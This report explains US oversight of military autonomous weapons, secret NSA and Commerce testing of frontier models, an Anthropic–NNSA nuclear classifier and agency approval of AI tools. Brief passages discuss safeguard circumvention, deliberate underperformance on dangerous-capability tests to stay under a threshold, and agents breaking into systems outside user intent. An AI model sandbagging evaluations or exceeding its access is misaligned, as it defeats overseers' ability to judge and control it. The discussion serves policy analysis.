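The testing rules apply to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and look for unexpected behavior. They must check that it withstands cyberattacks and, if it uses AI, that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. After later software changes, they must test the weapon again to make sure the changes have not weakened critical safety features.

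The directive sets no maximum error rate. Under it, minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and officials decide which levels are acceptable.

Autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Three top officials must all approve the weapon each time. The first review mostly examines designs and plans, and the second examines evidence.

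| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the system, training and doctrine allow for it |
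| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct bad behavior quickly |
| Legality | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

At the first review, the officials must also confirm that the design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

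In smaller programs, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so early research needs no senior approval. But putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding, so a program cannot avoid the second review by calling its weapon experimental.

An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the original approval. The directive does not set a numerical threshold for these changes. A working group of Pentagon officials supports the reviewers and can advise a military service on whether a weapon needs review, but only if the service asks.

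### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and fire only at objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

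Exempt weapons still go through ordinary purchasing approval, testing and legal review. The directive calls for purchasing rules requiring officials to document why an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon is exempt, but it does not call for them to publish their reasons.

Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive them in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver. A waiver covers only the senior review, so the separate duties to test the weapon and check its legality remain, but the three top officials no longer have to confirm that those duties were carried out properly.

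### Three cases

A warship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, too little time for an officer to approve each shot. A defense system that selects and fires at missiles by itself is an autonomous weapon, but it is exempt from senior review as long as the ship has a crew on board, an operator can stop the system, and it fires only at objects, not people.

Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a given model. The operator chooses a class of target but no particular tank, so the drone needs both reviews, even if it also has a mode in which the operator picks each target. If the Army later added trucks to the drone's targets, it would probably need further reviews.

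Autonomous weapons may already have killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets and that his side expected everything in the selected area to die. This is a manufacturer's account, but American reviewers of a similar weapon would have to determine whether having people choose the area was enough human judgment, and how well the drones could recognize a civilian who walked into it.

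The directive fits the third case least well. In it, a language model reads intelligence reports and ranks 50 possible targets, and an officer approves or rejects each one. If the model were part of a weapon system, the system would be semi-autonomous, because the definition of that term includes weapons that point out and prioritize targets for an operator. It would be exempt from senior review but would still need the tests and clear controls that the directive requires. If the model runs on a headquarters computer as separate planning software, the Pentagon can treat it as not a weapon system, and then none of the directive applies.

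The text does not settle which reading is right. It uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which covers one or more weapons and the related equipment, services and people they need. A lawyer could argue that targeting software is related equipment, or that it is not, because a headquarters uses it to plan and the weapons work without it.

The officer's approval may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran in 2026. That averages one attack every minute and a half, although many officers would have shared the work. An officer who must approve targets at that pace has little time to find an error in the model's reasoning. The gap has widened since Trump rescinded the 2024 Framework's rules for high-impact uses, which could have applied to such a tool.

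### Whether targeting software should count as a weapon

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants the Pentagon to close this gap by changing the definition so that the whole AI-enabled chain, from sensor to strike, counts as a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive's test is based on what a system does and doesn't mention what it is made of. Software can now combine sensor data, assign targets and determine when to strike, and CSIS expects it to do so soon without a human operator. The software would then be selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense, even if the drone carrying the explosive only followed its instructions.

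CSIS takes its main evidence from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides and software such as Ukraine's Delta coordinates them. It is inconsistent about how far autonomy has gone, first stating that no one has fielded a drone with full autonomy from start to finish and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

The proposed definition would also miss the third case. It covers any software agent that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", but the language model needs an officer's approval. CSIS adds that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include the ranking model, but perhaps also a program that reveals a target's location by translating an intercepted call.

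Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, replies that the definitions need only an update, while conceding that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made a similar case before the 2023 revision, opposing a broad rewrite but calling for the Pentagon to define newer terms, such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems".

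The narrower approach is more convincing for software that fires weapons by itself, because the existing definition already describes what such software does. The Pentagon would only need to clarify that a weapon system includes the software that commands it. Advisory software needs a different fix because a human selects the target. The Pentagon could extend the directive's testing and control requirements to any tool that recommends targets, without requiring three top officials to approve every version.

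Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the same gap in a June 12, 2026, letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons and by the recommendations of AI decision-support systems. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded system into harming allies or civilians so that the host country would expel American forces.

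### The missing update

The Pentagon had until September 3, 2026, to issue the new directive. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the department had already announced an update before Trump ordered one. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI center, considered 90 days a tight deadline.

The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version in mid-August. By early December there was no credible public report of a new one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without releasing it. The list includes other directives that only people with a department certificate can open, and one whose title is classified. If the update exists, its changes are not publicly known.

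Three recent defense acts require the Pentagon to inform Congress about autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2024 requires it to notify the defense committees of changes to the directive within 30 days. The act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers and amEnds the reporting rules to cover legal reviews, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

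The Senate's next defense bill would go further by writing some of the directive's testing rules into law and requiring the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS. It would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it leaves that phrase as vague as the directive does. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

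The public knows almost nothing about how the reviews work in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell the group whether any had done so since, and that September the department also declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the services proposed no weapons that needed review or officials reviewed some in secret.

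Human Rights Watch also objected that the 2023 directive does not make clear who decides whether a weapon needs review. This is a serious weakness, because a service that wants a weapon quickly has a reason to call it exempt. Human Rights Watch called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The group and the Harvard Human Rights Clinic warned that the text could make such weapons easier to develop. Their warning is plausible, because many officials had thought the weapons were banned and learned from the clearer text that they were not. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the Pentagon should build autonomous weapons at all.

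### New offices for autonomous warfare

While the directive's status remained unclear, the Pentagon reorganized its drone programs to move faster. It had set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and it requested roughly $54 billion for the group for fiscal 2027, according to CSIS. In July, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered a new portfolio manager position for offensive and defensive unmanned systems, which would answer directly to top leadership.

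On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with some of the powers of a military service. He wants to combine buying drones with using them so that troops and engineers can adapt the technology quickly, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

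Owen West, the head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, a temporary team that is still preparing the command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they plan to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027 and reach an initial working capability by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to their memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

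These offices oversee unmanned systems mainly as managers and buyers. The memo's mission statement is about building cheap, effective systems quickly, and none of the new posts has a role in the senior review under the 2023 directive. That directive applies to every combatant command, but it makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for testing weapons and submitting them for review. If the new command develops its own weapons, the Pentagon will have to give it those duties too. Rapid software changes could also trigger repeated reviews, which would pressure officials to treat each change as minor.

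### Nuclear decisions

The US policy of keeping a human in the loop for nuclear weapons comes from other documents. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out such a decision. In November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

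Trump rescinded the Framework, which ended its nuclear ban. NSPM-11 neither renews nor withdraws the commitment. The policy that Congress wrote into law remains, but it only states a principle and sets no testing or approval procedure.

The Senate's defense bill would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. As NOTUS describes it, the ban would cover the decision itself, so AI could still analyze the radar and satellite data a president would use to judge whether an attack is under way. Because that software is not a weapon, Directive 3000.09 would probably not apply to it.

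## Secret government testing of commercial frontier models

The Pentagon's weapons directive covers systems that the military develops or fields. Government testers also examine commercial models to find out what a model could do in dangerous hands, such as break into a power company's computers or help a novice make a nerve agent. This testing matters even if no agency ever uses the model, because its developer may be about to sell it to millions of people. Agencies run separate checks on the systems they plan to use themselves.

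Until mid-2026, a civilian center in the Commerce Department was the government's main tester of frontier models, and it published some of its results. In June 2026, President Trump gave the NSA the central role in judging the models' hacking ability, and officials have kept most of the new process secret.

### Who does the testing

General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023. The center works with developers and publishes advice. In April 2024 it issued a guide to deploying AI systems securely, together with other American agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. A guide from May 2025 covered protecting training data.

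By October 2026 the NSA had renamed the unit the Super Intelligence Security Center. That month the NSA and other agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent under test acts outside its user's intent, such as by breaking into a system it was not supposed to touch (NSA, 2026). The published guides give general security advice and do not reveal how the NSA scores a particular model.

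CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that the center would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI systems secure. The center still used that name in July 2026, but by late October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

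The center's mission changed when it was renamed. It still tests for dangerous capabilities, but now also compares American and foreign systems, looks for hidden malicious behavior in foreign ones, and argues abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Its charter, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to lead "unclassified evaluations" of them.

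The center's charter limits the evaluations it leads to unclassified ones, which seems to conflict with its latest agreements. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". The two documents may still be consistent, since the agreements could allow another agency to lead the classified testing. NIST did not announce that any classified test had taken place.

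That other agency would probably come from the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the center has chaired since November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Pentagon (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Members develop tests together and red-team models in fields that include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. Working together makes sense because no single agency has all the necessary knowledge. A computer scientist at Commerce can run a model but may be unable to judge its answer about uranium enrichment, and a colleague with the expertise to judge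 it may not be allowed to explain what is right or wrong.

### What an evaluation measures

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. When a model refuses to write an attack program, testers learn little about whether it could write one, and a determined user may find a way around the refusal. Testers therefore measure the underlying ability first and can examine the safeguards separately.

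The center evaluated GLM-5.2, for example, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

The center compared models on a scale where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about 91 percent. A threshold for dangerous hacking ability could in principle be a point on such a scale, but the NSA has not disclosed what form its threshold takes.

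GLM-5.2's safeguards performed unevenly. They allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models. GLM-5.2 resisted some attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open-weight models did. But NIST pointed out that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

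In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the center. The questions are ambiguous because a process for making a useful substance might also make a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that they were generally about 50 percent accurate, with the best at roughly 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful purpose. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

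### EO 14409 step by step

President Trump signed EO 14409 on June 2, 2026, after rejecting an earlier version in May, hours before a planned ceremony. The main change cut the government's preview from 90 days to 30. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called this a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

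Section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Agencies including the NSA develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. They determine how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and, where appropriate, Pentagon officials.
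3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get early access so they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1, the government could have it from August 2, about two months before the public.

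The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at cyberattacks would not qualify under the order's text, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

It is also slightly unclear what the NSA's director decides. The relevant sentence refers to "such a determination" immediately after a passage about setting the threshold. Most readers, including the law firm Ropes & Gray, take it to mean that the director also decides whether each model is over the threshold, which is the natural reading because someone has to apply the standard.

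Companies can decline to hand over a model, but they cannot decline an assessment. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that developers can turn down the program but "can't decline the label". The label imposes no duty on the company, but it marks the model as one the government wants to see early, and officials might find that label hard to ignore later.

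### Voluntary reviews and compulsory orders

EO 14409 does not require government review of major models before launch. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Some reports have nonetheless described the review as compulsory. *US Commerce Department Now Requires National Security Review* (2026), an article on a software vendor's website, said that major models now "need government review before launch". The title also attributes the requirement to the Commerce Department, which does not lead the process. Its secretary is one of several officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

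On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and the company suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by an advocacy group, states that the bureau had never before used this power to control access to a model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defense think tank, links the directive partly to a disagreement over a flaw that adversaries might use to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic first regained permission to offer Mythos 5 to a group of undisclosed partners, and the bureau lifted the controls entirely on June 30.

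OpenAI's case was less clear-cut. In late June the administration asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites sources who said Lutnick had warned Altman not to release the model publicly without prior approval. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had already been working with the administration on the release before the action against Anthropic. GPT-5.6 came out on July 9.

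Neither event contradicts the wording of the order. Section 3(c) states only that section 3 creates no licensing power, and section 5 preserves all existing agency powers under other laws, including the one the bureau used against Anthropic. A company deciding whether to volunteer a model in July 2026 would have known both that the review was optional and that the government had recently shut down a competitor's product in an afternoon. Ropes & Gray had warned that the voluntary process could become an expectation. The June events make that more likely, although they do not show that officials have punished a company for declining a review.

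### The unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary process. A White House official said they had met the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Staff from these and other companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House on August 4 to go over the process.

The order made the benchmark secret but did not classify the framework, which the White House withheld anyway. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official as saying that the lack of classification did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models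 remains hidden* (2026).

| Part of the process | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | Nothing specific, since the order makes them classified |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Nothing specific; officials share it "as appropriate" |
| Models found to be covered | No public list |
| Framework for companies | Only what people briefed on it told reporters |
| Companies taking part | No official list, though reporters have named some that attended the briefing |
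| Trusted partners | Neither the names nor the criteria |

The fullest account comes from people who described the meetings to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". These terms are much less precise than a score on a hacking benchmark. The secret threshold may be more precise, or officials may have left themselves room to decide case by case.

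Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Such models are close to the real product, but testing them this late leaves little time to fix a serious problem before launch. A group of officials from different agencies will review the models. During the review, each model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If so, the restriction would be significant, because developers often use their strongest models internally before selling them, and few earlier proposals covered that use. But "employees" could also mean government employees handling the company's property. Outsiders cannot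 tell which reading is correct without the text.

The framework excludes open-weight models and reportedly states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Early testing would be particularly useful for these models because a company cannot recall files that thousands of people have downloaded. By contrast, it can add safeguards to a closed model after launch or withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that most worry U.S. officials, though their developers would be unlikely to volunteer them to an American intelligence agency. The government can test those models only once they are public, as CAISSI did with GLM-5.2.

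Nolan found that some American companies that release open-weight models also fear the exclusion, because they think customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Others pointed out that the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles.

Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies involved. It argued that the text appeared to be unclassified, since officials had already shown it to private companies.

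### The NSA as tester and customer

The NSA has its own uses for the models it evaluates. In August 2026, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference, "We want access to all the models." He did not identify the companies involved or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased system. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* pointed out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on a government network or receiving a model only for security tests.

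Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA was experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's exports in June, parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

The NSA wants to keep criminals and foreign governments from getting a model that is very good at hacking, and it may want to use the model itself. These interests often align because early access serves both. They could conflict if a test revealed a flaw in widely used software. The NSA might want the software company to fix the flaw, or it might want to keep the flaw secret and exploit it abroad.

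EO 14409 leans toward fixing software flaws. It orders the creation of a clearinghouse, with the NSA among its founders, to find vulnerabilities and help distribute patches. It also calls for "use" requirements on the models that developers hand over. Those requirements belong in the unpublished framework, so the public cannot tell whether the NSA may use a model for its own operations during the 30-day preview. Kosiba said people would still check the agency's use of AI for compliance with surveillance law, but such compliance is separate from what a company has agreed to when it submits a model for testing.

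### The halt to published results

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISSI, then still called CAISI, to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's explanation that officials were increasingly worried about people misusing models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The instruction is not public, so it is unclear which results it covered or how long it was meant to last.

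Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that the center's reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped American businesses avoid them. He supported the NSA's involvement, but wanted the two organizations to work together and the center's research to be published "to the extent possible".

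Publication has since resumed, at least in part. The center finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and released its findings on July 17. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), is 21 pages long. The October release of DualChem also made public some results from a joint project, although Scale published them. No official has announced that the June instruction has ended.

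A report on a Chinese model that anyone can already download is weak evidence that the halt has ended, because it doesn't embarrass any American company and reveals little that a foreign laboratory could not find out for itself. The center had published similar work before the halt, such as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In late 2024, its predecessor had gone further by publishing tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, conducted jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. No comparable report on a new American model appears to have been published since June 2026. But such reports were already rare, so the center's earlier change of mission may explain their absence as much as the halt does.

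### How much needs to be secret

Officials have good reasons to hide the tests themselves. A realistic hacking benchmark may contain working attacks or describe flaws that nobody has fixed. A criminal could use detailed results to choose the best model for a particular kind of break-in. The choice of tasks might also reveal what the NSA considers difficult, and therefore something about its abilities.

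Published tests also become unreliable. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which means they do well on the familiar questions without becoming equally good at new ones. Scores on tests of dangerous abilities could also be too low, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail just enough of them to stay under the threshold while keeping most of its hacking skill.

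Secrecy harms developers first. They can ask whether a model is covered, but they may not learn the threshold in advance, and the order gives them no right of appeal. Suppose the benchmark gave a model credit for an attack that worked only because the testers had left a password in the test files. The developer would probably spot the mistake if it saw the records, but would have no grounds to object if it saw only the verdict. The opposite error would be worse for the public, since a dangerous model could pass and no outside researcher could notice.

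The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, nobody outside is well placed to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

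This would be an improvement, although the assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The proposal relies on centers that already work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. The centers could catch a technical error more easily than they could challenge a policy the Pentagon favored.

There is a strong argument for keeping test questions secret, but a weak one for withholding the rules around them. With DualChem, for example, Scale withheld the data so that models could not train on it, but still published the number of questions, an outline of the method and the overall scores. The NSA could similarly describe the kinds of ability it tests, the number of models it has assessed and how a developer can dispute a finding. Publishing the voluntary framework would carry even less risk, because it concerns matters such as confidentiality and access,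 and officials have already shared it with several competing companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The White House has not publicly given a reason that answers this criticism.

### A nuclear test across the secrecy barrier

In August 2025, Anthropic described a project on nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear stockpile and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. The project shows how a company and a secretive agency can test a model together when neither is allowed to show the other everything it knows.

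Specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration know which questions, if answered, would help someone build a nuclear bomb. Much of that knowledge is classified, so they cannot share it with software engineers who lack security clearances. Anthropic knows what people ask Claude, but it did not want to share its users' private conversations with the government.

| | NNSA | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
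| Kept to itself | Classified knowledge of nuclear weapons | Real users' conversations |
| Shared | A list of warning signs, and its judgment of test results | A copy of Claude, invented test prompts and the classifier's scores |

The work began in April 2024. Anthropic placed a version of Claude in a Top Secret computing environment, where NNSA's specialists could red-team it using knowledge they could not take outside. NNSA used the results to draw up a list of indicators for telling worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The list was controlled but not classified, so Anthropic's engineers could use it.

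The engineers then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. To test it without real conversations, they generated hundreds of artificial messages resembling what users might type, some dangerous and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts compared them with the answers they expected. The engineers then adjusted the classifier and tested it again.

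In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged no harmless ones. Anthropic put its overall accuracy at about 96 percent. Since its only errors were missed weapons prompts, these figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the test prompts were about nuclear weapons.

Real traffic is very different because almost everyone who asks about nuclear topics is a student, a patient or someone following the news. Among a million harmless conversations and ten dangerous ones, the classifier would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones at the tested rate. But if it wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the harmless ones, reviewers would also receive 10,000 false alarms. The test could not rule out such a rate, because even if it had included 100 harmless prompts and the classifier had flagged none of them, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly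 have been as high as 3 percent.

The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic began using it on real conversations. Events in the Middle East had led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these harmless exchanges. Anthropic used a second tool, which summarizes groups of related conversations, to recognize them as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's red team, who were testing harmful prompts without knowing it was running.

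Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a more basic objection in Wired, arguing that if Claude had never learned sensitive nuclear information, its failure to reveal any would not show that NNSA had asked the right questions. The objection applies more to the red-teaming than to the classifier, which assesses what users ask for as well as what Claude knows. Outsiders cannot resolve the objection because the red-teaming results remain secret.

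NNSA gave a developer a usable unclassified list without publishing its secrets, and other companies' engineers could work from such a list too. The NSA could try the same with hacking by turning its classified findings into warning signs that developers are allowed to see. But requests about hacking would be harder to sort than nuclear questions, because a security engineer checking a company's own network and a criminal attacking it may type exactly the same thing.

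## How agencies test and approve the AI they use

Before an agency gives its staff a commercial model, it has to check whether the system around the model protects secrets and keeps out intruders, and whether the model does its job well enough. American security rules are detailed and long established. The performance rules are newer, and the most detailed of them doesn't cover language models. The Pentagon publishes far more about both kinds of checks than the intelligence agencies do.

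### From requirement to daily use

Suppose a military headquarters wants a language model to summarize the intelligence reports that arrive overnight on its Secret network. Under the Pentagon's general rules for software and AI, the model would pass through roughly these steps, some of which can overlap:

| Step | Who acts | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Headquarters and a program manager | The task, its risks and the scores the model must reach |
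| Security authorization | Security assessors, then an authorizing official | Assessment results, known weaknesses and a signed authorization |
| Test and evaluation | Developer and government engineers, then a test organization working with real users | Test plan, data and report |
| Approval for use | The official responsible for the program | A decision to field the system, with any conditions |
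| Training | Headquarters | Instructions and training records |
| Monitoring | Program manager and system operators | Logs, performance scores and notes of unexpected behavior |
| Re-approval after an update | The same offices | New version number, new test results and a revised authorization |

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect in September, requires each part of the Pentagon to work out the risks of an AI tool for its particular use, set measurable benchmarks and verify before deployment that the tool meets them. The instruction sets no scores itself, so much depends on the benchmarks each part chooses. A headquarters could require that no more than one summary in 1,000 leave out a warning of an attack, whereas nobody could test a requirement that summaries be "accurate".

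The Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* adapts the Pentagon's standard security approval process, the Risk Management Framework, to AI. Assessors check, for example, who can log in, how the system encrypts data and whether an intruder could tamper with the model's files. The authorizing official, a senior person who answers for the risk, then decides whether the remaining weaknesses are acceptable and, if so, signs an authorization to operate. If the model runs in a commercial cloud, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's shared network, first issues a provisional authorization for the cloud service. In NSPM-12, the White House also requires national security systems to match or exceed NIST's cybersecurity standards unless the Committee on National Security Systems decides otherwise.

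A security authorization is weak evidence that a model's answers are right, since a model can pass every security check and still report a troop movement that never happened. When ChatGPT and Grok cleared Level 5 in August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that their hosting environment could hold sensitive unclassified data.

This difference matters because the September instruction tells authorizing officials to accept standard security evidence from one another to avoid repeating assessments. That makes sense for encryption, which works the same way at two different headquarters. But a model that summarizes supply reports accurately may do badly on intercepted conversations, so the second headquarters still needs its own benchmarks. The instruction makes each part of the Pentagon responsible for verifying those benchmarks, but it does not name an official who must sign off that a model is accurate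 enough.

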